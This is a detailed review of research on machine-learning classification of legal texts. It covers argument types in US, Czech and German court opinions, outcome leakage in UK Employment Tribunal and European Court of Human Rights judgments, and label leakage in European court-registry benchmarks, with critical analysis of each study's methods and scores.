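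Their codebook illustrates both styles with cases on the same statute, which bans discrimination at work. In the formal example, *Bostock v. Clayton County*, the Court looked up "discriminate" in a 1954 dictionary and concluded that an employer discriminates by intentionally treating someone worse because of sex. In the grand example, *Steelworkers v. Weber*, the Court rejected a literal reading that would have forbidden a voluntary affirmative action plan, because that reading would defeat the statute's purpose.

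Four law students labelled 2,748 paragraphs as formal, grand or neither. After weeks of practice, their agreement reached 0.63 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. By a common rule of thumb, even tentative conclusions require an alpha of at least 0.67. Formal reasoning made up 12% of paragraphs and grand reasoning 20%. The table gives F1 scores for the best fine-tuned model and for GPT-4, which received only written instructions.

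| Model | Macro-F1 | Grand | Formal | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBERT, fine-tuned | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4, given definitions | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4, given examples | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4, told to reason in steps | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.78 |

Answering "neither" every time would give a macro-F1 of about 0.27. GPT-4's score of 0.22 is puzzling because its three class scores average 0.46. Perhaps the calculation counted stray answers as extra classes. LegalBERT was about 20 points ahead even of that average, but the comparison used 2023 models, and current prompted models are far stronger. Thalken and Stiglitz later fine-tuned a large language model on expert labels of this kind and applied it to the Court's opinions from 1870 to 2024.

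LegalBERT may have relied on signal words, because the researchers chose the paragraphs so that at least half contained a term they associated with one of the styles, such as "dictionary" and "plain meaning" for formal, or "legislative history" and "social" for grand. They don't report how well the list alone would do. But only 32% of the paragraphs were formal or grand, so if a rule flagged every paragraph with a listed term, at least 36% of its flags would be wrong. On the simpler task of separating formal and grand paragraphs from the rest, 27% of LegalBERT's flags were wrong, and it found 81% of the formal and grand paragraphs. It had therefore learned something beyond the list, though that could just be more vocabulary.

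### Eight kinds of argument in Czech decisions

*Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (Koref, Held and colleagues, 2025) used narrower labels. Law students marked eight types of argument in 272 decisions of the two Czech supreme courts, and a more senior expert settled their disagreements. About 87% of the 9,183 paragraphs contained no argument. The researchers measured agreement at two stages, again with a version of Krippendorff's alpha. The last column shows the F1 for each type from the best model, a fully fine-tuned Llama with 8 billion parameters.

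| Argument | What the court relies on | Paragraphs | Human agreement | Model F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | Wording or grammar of the provision | 108 | 0.54, 0.28 | 57.6 |
| Systemic | How the provision fits with other law | 208 | 0.35, 0.42 | 34.8 |
| Case law | A specific earlier decision | 707 | 0.95, 0.94 | 79.5 |
| Doctrine | Textbooks and scholarly commentary | 68 | 0.94, 0.90 | 63.9 |
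| Historical | What the lawmakers intended | 58 | 0.68, 0.80 | 36.2 |
| Principles and values | Fundamental rights, or principles such as good faith | 311 | 0.76, 0.65 | 74.8 |
| Teleological | The purpose of the provision | 315 | 0.63, 0.65 | 55.1 |
| Practical consequences | What would happen under one reading or another | 138 | 0.20, 0.21 | 46.9 |

These scores average 56.1. Koref and colleagues also report a balanced F1 of 77.5, which averages the F1 for finding an argument type with the F1 for recognising its absence. Absence is easy to recognise because most paragraphs contain no argument, so a model that never found any would still score 49.4.

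The model scored best on case law, a label that applies only when the court cites a particular decision. The citation defines the label, so using it isn't a shortcut, but finding a citation is little evidence that a model can follow reasoning. The number of examples doesn't fully explain the differences in score. The doctrine label had half as many paragraphs as the practical consequences label but scored much higher, probably because commentary is easier to spot and the students nearly always agreed on it.

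The model often mistakenly chose the label for practical consequences when a court discussed consequences because a legal rule required it to, rather than as a reason for reading the rule in a certain way. A court deciding whether to suspend a tax demand, for example, may have to consider the harm that immediate payment would cause. The model seems to have recognised talk of consequences more reliably than the role that talk played in the argument. Legal experts judged roughly half of its mistakes on this label reasonable, so the distinction is hard for people to draw too.

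### From single arguments to whole decisions

The Czech project also labelled each decision as formalistic or not. Suppose a party files an appeal one day after a 15-day deadline because their lawyer was in hospital. A formalistic judge dismisses the appeal because the statute has no exception, while another judge might accept it after considering the purpose of the deadline and the unfairness of dismissal.

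Koref and colleagues compared three ways to predict this label on 29 test decisions. Two used a small neural network, which was given statistics about arguments marked either by people or by models. The third used a fine-tuned ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT that accepts much longer texts, which predicted the label directly from the decision's text.

| Input to the classifier | Balanced F1 | Correct out of 29 |
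|---|---|---|
| Arguments marked by people | 91.7 | 26.7 |
| Arguments marked by models | 83.8 | 24.7 |
| Text of the decision | 82.2 | 24.0 |

The last column follows from the reported recall figures, which seem to average several runs. Always answering "formalistic" would get 17 right.

The network that scored 91.7 received only the length of the decision, the number of arguments, their average length and the share of each type, not the text itself, so the score doesn't measure legal understanding. The people who assigned the overall label had also considered how often each type appeared, so the score partly measures how consistent they were with themselves. Still, it shows that the mix of arguments carries most of the information needed for the label.

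The models got about two fewer of the 29 decisions right when they used their own marks instead of the human ones. They still did better than when they read the decisions directly, but by less than one decision, which is too small a difference to mean anything. The better reason to prefer the separate steps is that a person can check the marked arguments, as they can the extracted facts in Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec's work on appeals courts.

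A model could use a decision's length as a shortcut, since courts often dismiss appeals on procedural grounds in short decisions. But length isn't purely a proxy, because giving few reasons was one of the criteria for formalism. Koref and colleagues found that appeals to principles and values were the strongest sign of a non-formalistic decision, but they don't report how well length alone would predict formalism.

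### When the label depends on another sentence

German lawyers traditionally distinguish four accepted ways of interpreting a statute, called canons: by its wording (grammatical), its place among other provisions (systematic), the legislature's intention (historical) and the statute's purpose (objective-teleological). *Classifying Interpretive Canons at the Sentence Level* (Ringe, 2026) tested whether models could identify these canons in 28 decisions of the German Federal Constitutional Court.

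One of Ringe's examples is a sentence about section 46 of the electoral act, with the statute's word "redetermination" in quotation marks. The court was using section 46 to work out when an "electoral act" ends under section 37, so the sentence is a systematic argument about section 37. Read by itself, though, it looks like a grammatical argument about section 46. Because the wording alone isn't enough to tell which it is, Ringe gave the models both the sentence and the claim it might support, along with some of the surrounding text.

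He tested four large models from 2026 with written instructions and no fine-tuning. Average F1 across the models and two sets of instructions was 82.9 for grammatical arguments, 70.9 for objective-teleological, 70.2 for historical and 58.4 for systematic. Answering "yes" every time would score 40. The scores are rough because each canon had only about 30 positive test examples and one annotator supplied all the labels.

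Ringe's error analysis is the most direct evidence here that models use signal words. The models tended to label an argument grammatical if it contained the word "Wortlaut" (wording) and systematic if it cited any other provision. They also missed systematic arguments that named no second provision, and later sentences of long arguments when those sentences lacked the usual cue words. Ringe doesn't report how many errors followed each pattern or any results from removing the words. He didn't fine-tune these models, so their reliance on these words can't have come from training on his labels.

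### Signal words, period, author and area of law

A signal word can be good evidence for a label. Annotators using the Czech guidelines had to look out for words like "purpose" and "aim", so a model that uses them is partly doing what the annotators did. But these words and the argument don't always occur together. "The purpose of the hearing was to question the witness" contains no argument from purpose, while "Parliament wanted to stop winter evictions, so 'tenant' must include lodgers" is an argument from purpose that uses neither word. Testing a model on pairs like these would show whether it had learned to recognize the argument or only the words, but none of these studies reports such a test. Koref and colleagues told annotators to ignore arguments that the court rejected, and scoring the model separately on those passages would be almost as useful.

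A model can also use subject matter as a cue. In *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025) fine-tuned four small models to separate arguments from other sentences, using 17 datasets from outside the law, including student essays and election debates. The models did well on the dataset they had trained on and much worse on the others. Sentences with and without arguments had nearly the same structure but different content words, so a model could identify arguments by their topic. In court opinions, a model might similarly learn to associate civil rights cases with grand reasoning. *Bostock* and *Weber* would make a good test, because they interpret the same statute in opposite styles. None of the studies of legal arguments reports scores separately for each area of law.

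The court's identity is a weak cue to whether a decision is formalistic, at least for the Czech decisions. Annotators labelled 64% of the Supreme Court's decisions and 50% of the Supreme Administrative Court's as formalistic, so guessing from the court alone would be right 59% of the time, no better than always answering "formalistic".

A more serious concern for the US model is that it may have learned to recognise when an opinion was written. Thalken and colleagues used LegalBERT to estimate the share of formal reasoning in each year. It declined after 1905, fell sharply in 1937 and rose in the 1980s, much as historians had described. This supports the labels, but it is weaker evidence that the model identified the kind of argument, because a model that simply labelled 1890s prose as formal would produce a similar curve. Its accuracy at separating formal from grand paragraphs written in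 the same year would help show which it had learned. The researchers also split paragraphs at random and don't mention keeping those from the same opinion together, so the model may have trained on other parts of the opinions it was tested on. They replaced case citations with a tag only to make the students' reading easier, but this also removed one clue to the date.

The justice who wrote an opinion could be a cue for the same reason. Stiglitz and Thalken found that only about 15% to 20% of justices changed their style of reasoning during their careers, so a model that recognised a justice's prose could often predict the label. This cue might also partly explain the finding, since a model that labelled paragraphs by their author's usual style of reasoning would make every justice look consistent.

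### Masking names only during training

Bergam, Allaway and McKeown (2022), in *Legal and Political Stance Detection of SCOTUS Language*, did test a suspected cue, though on a different label. Their models had to decide whether a Supreme Court opinion answered yes or no to the legal question in the case, such as whether compulsory religious exercises in Pennsylvania schools violated religious freedom. A harder version of the task added a third answer, "neutral", for opinions that the researchers had paired with unrelated questions.

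The training texts had names, dates and similar details masked, but kept the names of laws. The test texts were unmasked. This is the reverse of a reliance test, since the model can't learn from those details in training but is tested on texts that contain them. The scores are F1.

| Model | Yes/no | Change with masking | With neutral | Change with masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts, linear classifier | 41.4 | +1.8 | 26.5 | +3.1 |
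| Word counts, neural network | 50.0 | −0.2 | 32.0 | −0.5 |
| BERT | 50.4 | −3.3 | 36.9 | −1.8 |
| CaseLaw-BERT | 47.6 | +1.6 | 38.3 | +2.0 |
| LegalBERT | 52.8 | +0.2 | 47.4 | −5.7 |
| BERT with layers trained on legal text | 55.6 | −2.2 | 41.4 | +0.8 |

When names were masked in training but not in testing, six scores rose and six fell. Bergam and colleagues suggest that masking helped some models by removing misleading signals, while encountering real names only at test time hurt others' performance. Both effects could occur in the same model and cancel out. Masking the names in both training and testing would separate the two effects.

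But chance is a simpler explanation for most of the changes. Most are three points or less, and the dataset was too small for the researchers to mark differences as significant. Random guessing would score about 50 on the yes/no task, so most of these models had learned very little that masking could reveal or disrupt. LegalBERT's score fell the most, by 5.7 points. This might be because a model trained on masked text can't learn that an opinion and a question are more likely to belong together when the same state or company appears in both. However, CaseLaw-BERT improved on the same task.

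Even with names masked, a model could also use whether an opinion is a dissent to guess its label. The researchers inferred each label from who won and whether the opinion was for the majority or a dissent, without anyone reading the opinion. A "yes" always favoured the petitioner, the party that brought the case to the Court. Petitioners win most Supreme Court cases, so a model could do better than chance by answering "no" whenever it recognised a dissent.

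### Recognising an argument and assessing it

Even a model that labelled every paragraph correctly would identify only the kind of argument a court made, not whether the argument was good. In *Bostock*, the majority and the dissenting justices both argued from the ordinary meaning of the statute but reached opposite results. "Formal" is a reasonable label for both sides, so the label doesn't help a lawyer decide which side was right.

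Ringe deliberately kept identifying the kind of argument a court makes separate from judging whether the argument is sound. He used definitions from the legal theorist Karl Larenz, who held that only views left unchallenged in the legislature's deliberations show what it intended. Ringe dropped this condition, partly because applying it would have meant judging whether the court had interpreted the statute soundly.

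The Czech annotators sometimes considered whether one decisive principle outweighed many minor references to the statute's text. The network that scored 91.7 had no information about which arguments were decisive, so it can't have weighed them. It still labeled nearly all the decisions correctly, probably because counting the arguments usually led to the same label as weighing them.

None of these studies had a model write an argument. To do that, a model would have to find the provisions and facts that support a position and respond to the other side's arguments. A model can recognise an argument from purpose without being able to do either.

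## Phrases that give away the outcome in UK Employment Tribunal judgments

Employment tribunals are the UK's specialist courts for disputes between workers and employers, such as claims of unfair dismissal, discrimination or unpaid wages. The worker sets out the claim on a standard form and the employer responds on another. A lawyer would use these two forms to estimate the worker's chances, but researchers can rarely get them, so they train models on published judgments instead, which the tribunal writes after deciding who wins.

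### Why a judgment is a poor stand-in for the case file

Suppose a shop worker writes on her claim form that her manager dismissed her without a hearing, and the employer responds that it held a hearing and she didn't attend. If the tribunal believes her, its judgment may state as fact that the employer dismissed her without a hearing. That sentence doesn't state the result of the case, but a model trained on the judgment still has an easier task than a lawyer with the two forms, because the tribunal has already settled the main dispute.

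Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, explain why the facts in a judgment differ from those presented earlier. Each side revises its account to answer the other, witnesses depart from their earlier statements, and the court leaves out facts that don't bear on the rules it applies. Judges usually finalise the facts only when they reach judgment, as *Legal Fact Prediction* (2024) points out, so a forecast made before judgment can't use them.

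*Discovering Significant Topics from Legal Decisions with Selective Inference* (2024) expresses the problem as a formula, which in simplified form is

text = t(outcome, case, judge's style),

where t is the process of writing the decision. A model that predicts the outcome from the text therefore has an input that already depends on the outcome. The paper deletes the passages and phrases that reveal the result, but accepts that some information about the outcome may remain.

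Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols distinguish three tasks that researchers often call prediction, in *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (2022).

| Task | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Identification | The whole judgment, including the result |
| Classification (they call it categorisation) | Text written after the decision, with the result removed |
| Forecasting | Only material that existed before the decision |

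Identifying the outcome in a judgment often takes only a keyword search. A worker or lawyer wants to forecast the outcome before the tribunal decides. Medvedeva and McBride reviewed 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions and found only 12 with data suitable for forecasting. Some papers that used judgments reported accuracy of 98% or 99%, while only one of those that forecast from text exceeded 70%.

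These papers cover different courts, so comparing them can't show how much outcome leakage raises classification scores. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) warns that including the verdict "vastly inflates" accuracy. That is plainly right for identification, but the effect is less obvious once researchers have removed the verdict. Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023) wrote in *Human Performance on the AI Legal Case Verdict Classification Task* that the remaining text might contain clues to the verdict, but that nobody had proven it.

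### The same human rights cases before and after judgment

European Court of Human Rights cases allow a direct comparison between facts written before the judgment and facts taken from it. For roughly 15% to 20% of applications, the court sends the accused government a summary of the applicant's account, with questions to answer, and publishes this document, often years before judgment. In *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, Medvedeva, Üstün and colleagues (2021) trained and tested models on these early documents, then did the same with the facts from the final decisions in the same cases. They tested a linear classifier and two fine-tuned language models, always on cases decided in the year after the training data ended. The scores are macro-F1.

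| Test year | Linear: early document | Linear: final facts | Hierarchical BERT: early document | Hierarchical BERT: final facts | LegalBERT: early document | LegalBERT: final facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 64 | 75 | 66 | 82 | 58 | 82 |
| 2017 | 65 | 78 | 66 | 84 | 64 | 84 |
| 2018 | 66 | 78 | 67 | 83 | 64 | 86 |
| 2019 | 65 | 79 | 64 | 92 | 60 | 90 |
| 2020 | 61 | 62 | 60 | 56 | 57 | 57 |

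From 2016 to 2019, the language models scored 16 to 30 points lower on the early documents. In 2019, hierarchical BERT predicted 65% of outcomes correctly, while always answering "violation" would have been right 58% of the time. The fine-tuned models' advantage over the linear classifier also disappeared.

In the 2020 results, the gap closed because scores on the final facts fell sharply, and Medvedeva and colleagues could not explain why. A change in the court's drafting habits could have this effect, but they found no change in format, vocabulary or average length.

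The researchers attribute the usual gap to the ruling's influence on how the court words the facts. To rule out length as the cause, they cut the final facts to the length of the early documents and reran the linear classifier, which did about as well as before. But the gap could also exist because the early documents give only the applicant's side and so lack information that a lawyer would want. Another possible cause is that the researchers counted some inadmissible cases as non-violations, and Santosh and colleagues later found that the court formats the facts of inadmissible cases differently.

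I suspect the format explains a good part of the gap for hierarchical BERT, which received only the first eight paragraphs of the facts. Medvedeva and colleagues describe those paragraphs as generally about the procedure and the applicant, so a score of 92 from them is suspicious. Their length check wouldn't have caught this, since it cut text from the middle and left the opening intact. The experiment is strong evidence that classification scores overstate how well a model can forecast, but much weaker evidence that hindsight in the wording is the reason.

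### Predicting the outcome of 33,158 tribunal claims

Watson and colleagues point out in their July 2026 study of employment tribunals that switching to early documents removes relevant information along with the leakage. They instead kept the text from judgments and removed phrases they suspected of giving away the outcome.

They divided 13,253 judgments into 33,158 claims, because a tribunal can uphold a worker's claim for unpaid wages and reject her discrimination claim in the same judgment. For each claim, the models received a summary of the facts, about 80 tokens long, and a description of the claim in a few words, such as "discrimination due to age". GPT-4 had extracted the summaries from the judgments for an earlier dataset by Xie, Steffek and colleagues (2024), *The CLC-UKET Dataset*, and DeepSeek extracted the descriptions. The instructions for the summaries were meant to keep the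 outcome out, so Xie and colleagues called their task prediction. Under the three-way distinction it is classification, because the facts still come from the judgment.

A large language model also labelled the 32,030 training claims as "win", "loss" or "other". A legal expert labelled the 1,128 test claims with access to the full judgments. No judgment had claims in both sets. "Loss" included claims that the worker withdrew or settled, although a settlement can be a good result for a worker.

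The best model was a linear classifier that used only three-word phrases. Another linear classifier used the output of a small language model whose weights stayed fixed, and DeepSeek was prompted with written instructions. None of the models was a fine-tuned language model. Two law PhD students specialising in employment law also predicted the outcomes from the same short texts.

| Predictor | Macro-F1 |
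|---|---|
| DeepSeek, instructions only | 47 |
| Law PhD students | about 51 |
| DeepSeek, with five solved examples | 54 |
| Linear classifier using three-word phrases | 62.3 |

(The paper states that every model beat the students, but DeepSeek without examples did not.)

The classifier's lead over the students doesn't show that it knew more law. It could learn from 32,030 labelled claims how often each type of claim succeeds and how summaries of winning and losing claims tend to read. The students were advised to spend about a minute and a half on each claim. Macro-F1 also gives the small "other" class a third of the weight. Steffek (2026), a co-author of both studies, reports in the slides *AI-based Court Outcome Prediction* that human experts in the earlier study of whole cases did better than the models on wins and losses and worse on partial wins and "other" outcomes.

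People generally seem to find it hard to classify cases from the facts alone. Mumford and colleagues asked 41 final-year students to do this for human rights cases about fair trials. The students were right 51% of the time, while always answering "violation" would have been right 60% of the time. Those who had studied human rights law did no better. A model can therefore beat people who have only the facts without being very accurate.

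### Clean and leaky claims

While making their predictions, the two students also marked any claim whose summary or description gave away the outcome. Together they marked 289 of the 1,128 test claims (25.6%), counting any claim that either student marked, even though the summaries were supposed to omit the outcome. Watson and colleagues called these claims "leaky" and the rest "clean", and scored the models on each group separately.

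All but one of the standard classifiers did substantially better on the leaky claims than on the clean ones. The exception, which used single words, scored 0.01 lower on the leaky claims. The researchers suggest that it couldn't recognise multi-word giveaways such as "judgment for claimant". This explanation makes sense for a word like "dismissed", which may refer to the worker or the claim, but "withdrawn" can give away a result by itself.

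The gap is consistent with the models using the giveaways, but it compares different claims, and the leaky ones may be easier to predict even without them. For example, a summary might state that a worker filed five months late and that the tribunal refused to extend the deadline. The refusal gives away the outcome, but the late filing is a good legal reason to expect a loss, and both sides knew about it beforehand. A model that used only the filing date would also do well on this claim. The two groups may also have different shares of wins, losses and other outcomes, which affects macro-F1. Deleting the giveaway from each leaky claim by hand and testing the model again would avoid both problems.

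The clean group may include some leaky claims. The paper describes leaky claims as having explicit or implicit giveaways, but the students were told to look for outcomes explicitly revealed in the text. They could reasonably have left a claim unmarked if its summary only hinted at the result.

### How the researchers chose the suspect phrases

The best classifier used the 5,000 most common three-word phrases. Watson and colleagues had DeepSeek judge whether each phrase plausibly revealed the outcome, without access to the outcomes or the classifier's weights. It flagged 200, or 4%. Flagged phrases were more likely than the others to have large weights in the classifier. Heavily weighted phrases included "claimant failed to", which pointed to a loss, and "unauthorised deduction from", which pointed to a win.

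The second example, "unauthorised deduction from wages", is a poor one because it is a standard name for a type of claim, and a worker could write it on the form before any decision was made. If such claims usually succeed, the phrase is a proxy cue rather than outcome leakage, because it predicts a win without revealing one. "Sought to amend", another flagged phrase, can also describe a request made before the decision, though it may indicate that the judgment dealt only with a preliminary question.

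Two legal experts, a professor and a PhD candidate, independently judged whether each of 30 sampled phrases gave away the outcome. They agreed with each other on 73% of the phrases. DeepSeek agreed with the PhD candidate on 67% and with the professor on 53%. This agreement with DeepSeek is weak. DeepSeek had flagged 20 of the 30 phrases, so a reviewer who called every phrase a giveaway would also have agreed with it on 67%, and one who tossed a coin would have agreed on about half.

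The sample also included only ten of the 4,800 phrases that DeepSeek had not flagged, too few to estimate how many giveaways it missed. If one in twenty of those 4,800 were giveaways, DeepSeek would have missed 240, more than it flagged in total.

### Three tests with the 200 phrases

Watson and colleagues used the flagged phrases in a cue-only baseline, a reliance test and a retraining test. All three used linear classifiers with three-word phrases as input.

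| Training text | Test text | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All phrases | All phrases | 62.27 |
| Only the 200 | Only the 200 | 56.07 |
| All phrases | Without the 200 | 60.85 |
| Without the 200 | Without the 200 | 61.62 |

A cue-only baseline, a classifier given 4% of the phrases, came within about six points of the full classifier and did better than the students. The paper takes this as evidence that phrases that reveal the outcome are enough for good performance.

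But outcome leakage alone probably can't account for the score. A model that got every leaky claim right and guessed between "win" and "loss" for the rest would have a macro-F1 of about 53 if the leaky claims had the same mix of outcomes as the whole dataset. (The figure would be higher if most of the leaky claims were in the small "other" class.) The real classifier scored 56 and surely made some mistakes on the leaky claims, so the 200 phrases must also have helped with claims that the students considered clean. Either the students missed many subtle giveaways or, as I think more likely, some of the phrases identify the type of claim or the stage of the case. The study doesn't include a baseline with 200 equally common phrases that DeepSeek had not flagged, so it's unclear how much better, if at all, the flagged ones predict outcomes.

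Removing the phrases at test time lowered the score by only 1.42 points. If accuracy fell by the same amount, the model would get about 16 more of the 1,128 claims wrong. The paper gives no confidence interval for the difference, so part of it could be due to chance. Such a small drop is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of models of this kind as "relying heavily" on a few revealing phrases. In the human rights cases, by contrast, removing paragraph numbers lowered a fine-tuned model's score by about 30 points.

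The test may still understate how much the classifier relied on leakage, because the phrases overlap. The sentence "The claimant failed to establish that she was disabled" contains "claimant failed to", "the claimant failed" and "failed to establish". If DeepSeek flagged only the first and the researchers removed only that phrase from the classifier's input, the other two would still indicate a loss.

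The retrained classifier scored 61.62, only 0.65 points below the original. Watson and colleagues conclude that models can still extract "genuine legal signals" once the shortcuts are gone, and Steffek writes in a slide presentation, "Shortcut learning can be remedied". The result shows that the classifier could replace the 200 phrases with other information, but not which information it used. It may have used the facts, the type of claim or giveaways that DeepSeek missed. Similarly, the model that Santosh and colleagues retrained without paragraph numbers could still use a stock sentence.

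These results may not carry over to models trained on whole judgments. GPT-4 had reduced each judgment to a summary of about 80 tokens and was instructed to leave out the outcome, so the summaries probably contained far fewer giveaways than the originals. The tests also don't show how a fine-tuned language model would respond. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models, BERT and T5, on the earlier whole-case version of the task, and both models beat GPT-4 prompted with instructions. An obvious next step is to run the three tests on those models.

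### What genuine legal signal would need

The remaining signal counts as free of leakage only if it works on text written before the decision. Medvedeva and McBride accept that researchers can train a model on judgments as long as they test it on earlier material, so a useful first test of the retrained classifier would need only a few hundred pairs of confidential claim and response forms with known outcomes, not thousands. A large fall in its score would be ambiguous, because the forms also lack the evidence from the hearing, but a small one would be good evidence that the classifier hadn't depended on hindsight.

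Even a successful forecast could rest on proxy cues. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) forecast US civil cases using only filings from before the outcome. The forecasts were right for about 60% of documents, compared with 45% for always choosing the most common outcome. The most confident forecasts of a win or loss were right for 95% to 97% of documents, but only about 5% of documents got such a forecast. The strongest predictor was the outcome of comparable earlier cases, followed by the area of law and the types of parties. The paper likens the use of comparable cases to reasoning by analogy. That may be fair if the cases are alike in legally relevant ways, but a model could also do well by learning that a certain type of claimant usually loses.

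The same is possible in the employment tribunals. Steffek reports that adding the type of decision and patterns in judges' past decisions raised a model's F1 on tribunal cases to 65.21, about five points above the best alternative.

A stricter test would therefore start with a baseline that predicts outcomes from the type of claim alone, which Watson and colleagues don't report. A model that had learned some employment law should beat that baseline by distinguishing between claims of the same type. Its predictions should also depend on the legally relevant facts rather than the wording. In the shop worker's case, adding a fair hearing before her dismissal should make the model less confident that she will win, but replacing "the claimant failed to attend work" with "the claimant did not attend work" should not change its prediction.

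## Labels printed in the document: benchmarks built from European court registries

Many European courts publish their decisions in an online registry that stores each text with metadata such as the court, the document type and the area of law. Researchers can use these fields as labels instead of paying lawyers to annotate the texts. The technical guide from Rechtspraak (2019), the Dutch judiciary, lists fields for all three. The document type is either an *uitspraak*, a court's decision, or a *conclusie*, advice to the Supreme Court from its procurator general.

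But these labels often appear at the top of the document too, because courts head their decisions with their own name and the kind of ruling. A decision of France's highest ordinary court opens with "Cour de cassation", and in one benchmark the correct label for the type of court is "cassation". Unlike the phrases that reveal who won a UK employment claim, this heading would be the same whoever won, but a model can still answer correctly by copying a word from it.

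### Five registries and nine prompted models

In *UA-Legal-Bench*, Ovcharov (2026) took labels from Ukraine's registry of 99.5 million decisions and tested 11 language models on five tasks: identifying the type of case, the form of the judgment, the outcome, the legal provisions cited and the subject. He presented the benchmark as a test of legal reasoning and argued that naming the form of a judgment requires understanding the document's procedural nature. But a model with 12 billion parameters named the form correctly 51.8% of the time from instructions alone and 90.4% of the time when the instructions included three solved examples. This gain suggests that the model learned which label goes with which kind of heading, since three examples can't teach it much Ukrainian procedure.

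His follow-up, Multi-Legal-Bench (2026), applies these tasks to decisions from France, the Netherlands, Poland, the Czech Republic and Lithuania. Not every registry supplied labels for every task, which left 12 usable combinations of country and classification task, with 495 to 998 decisions in each. Tasks with the same name can also differ between countries. "Court type" means the level of the court in France, but in Lithuania it means whether the case is civil, criminal or one of two administrative kinds.

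Ovcharov tested nine large models: Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 3.3, Mistral Large 3, Nemotron Super 3, Nova Pro and two sizes of Qwen3. Each received up to 6,000 characters of a decision and a short instruction listing the possible answers. He didn't fine-tune any of them, so the results can't show what a model learns from these labels.

The same data problem would affect a fine-tuned model, though, quite possibly more severely. Fine-tuning strengthens whatever predicts the label, and few features predict it as well as the label's own name printed in the document. The name is also usually near the start, within the 512 tokens that BERT accepts. A prompted model has to connect the heading with one of the listed answers, whereas fine-tuning gives a model hundreds or thousands of examples of that connection.

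### A keyword scan without a model

To test how well decisions can be classified from the printed labels alone, Ovcharov wrote a program that searches the first 1,500 characters of a decision for the names of the possible labels and returns the longest match. This cue-only baseline uses no model and no training.

The scan identified the form of Dutch documents correctly 96% of the time, compared with 50% for always guessing the most common answer. It identified the French court type correctly 84% of the time, compared with 33% for the same guessing strategy. For the form of Polish judgments, the scan was right 66% of the time and guessing 33%, and the best of the nine models beat the scan by only about seven points.

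The Polish figure probably reflects overlap among the three labels, which are *wyrok* (a judgment), *wyrok* with written reasons, and *postanowienie* (an order). If the scan finds the word *wyrok* in both kinds of judgment, it labels one kind correctly and the other incorrectly. If it also labels orders correctly, its accuracy would be about two-thirds.

Some of the leakage came from a registry's website rather than the court. Every Lithuanian decision originally came with a header that stated the type of case. Removing it lowered the scan's accuracy on that task from 75% to 49%, still well above the 25% for always giving the same answer.

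### Masking the label names

Ovcharov then masked the label names in the documents and reran the nine models on the six tasks where the scan had beaten a baseline that always gives the most common answer. To check the masking, he reran the scan, and its score fell to the level of that baseline on all six tasks.

He also used McNemar's test to check whether each change in a model's accuracy could be due to chance. The test uses only the documents that a model got right in one version and wrong in the other. If masking made no difference, roughly as many answers should change from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Nine models and six tasks make 54 comparisons, and two or three would look significant by luck at the usual 5% level, so he applied a correction that sets a stricter threshold for each.

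| Task | Most common answer | Scan | Models, names intact | Models, names masked | Models with a significant fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch document form | 50% | 96% | 99.4–100% | 52.3–99.9% | 6 of 9 |
| French court type | 33% | 84% | 99.1–99.9% | 92.4–99.9% | 4 of 9 |
| French judgment form | 21% | 45% | 54.3–77.5% | 31.4–74.5% | 7 of 9 |
| Polish judgment form | 33% | 66% | 67.1–73.8% | 57.1–70.6% | 6 of 9 |
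| Czech judgment form | 50% | 56% | 57.8–95.5% | 44.9–91.3% | 8 of 9 |
| Lithuanian case type | 25% | 49% | 72.9–98.6% | 50.3–95.7% | 8 of 9 |

Accuracy fell significantly in 39 of the 54 comparisons. The largest drop was on the Dutch task, where the smaller Qwen3 model (32 billion parameters) fell from 99.8% to 52.3%. Half of the documents are decisions and half are advice, so a program that always gives the same answer would score 50%.

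Missing information can't explain that fall, because four other models scored 95% or more on the same masked documents. A reader can tell advice from a ruling without the word *conclusie*, since advice recommends a result and a ruling orders it. Unfamiliar gaps can confuse any model, so they may have caused part of Qwen3's 47-point drop. A few gaps in otherwise readable text are unlikely to account for most of it, but masking equally common words unrelated to the label would show how much they contributed.

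Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy changed by less than a point on five of the tasks and fell significantly only on Czech judgment form, from 95.5% to 91.3%. It was the strongest model tested, and testing it alone would have suggested that the printed labels have little effect on accuracy. Seven of the other eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may well behave more like Sonnet 5.

A model's reliance on printed labels also varies from task to task. Llama 4 Maverick lost half a point on the Dutch task and 24.8 points on the Czech one. Llama 3.3 lost 22.9 points on French judgment form but did slightly better on the Polish task with the names masked.

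### When a cue is available but models don't need it

The models' near-perfect scores on French court type do not come mostly from copying the court's name. Masking cut the scan's score from 84% to 33%, but five of the nine models had no significant fall, and the worst model still scored 92.4%.

These models may still use the court's name when it is there, but they don't depend on it, because the rest of the heading contains the same information. A Cour de cassation decision that Ovcharov prints also gives a "pourvoi" number, the reference for an appeal to that court. Another of his examples, from a court of first instance, is headed "jugement", while the two higher courts in his examples call their rulings "arrêt". A model that knows these terms can work out the court without the name.

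In the Polish result, the models mostly reach their scores by some means other than keyword search. When names are masked, the keyword scan falls to 33%, but the models still score between 57% and 71%. With names intact, the models score only slightly higher than the scan, so this result, too, is easy to misread as showing that they do little more than search for keywords.

The Czech task shows the opposite error. The scan beat the most common answer by only six points, which would normally suggest little leakage, but masking lowered the scores of five of the models by 15 to 26 points, three of them to about 51%. The scan is probably too crude for these documents, which all come from the Constitutional Court. The court's judgments often mention the lower court's order that the applicant is challenging, so the words for "judgment" and "order" can both appear near the top. The scan then returns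 the longer word, which in Czech is "order". A language model can use the context to tell which word describes the document itself.

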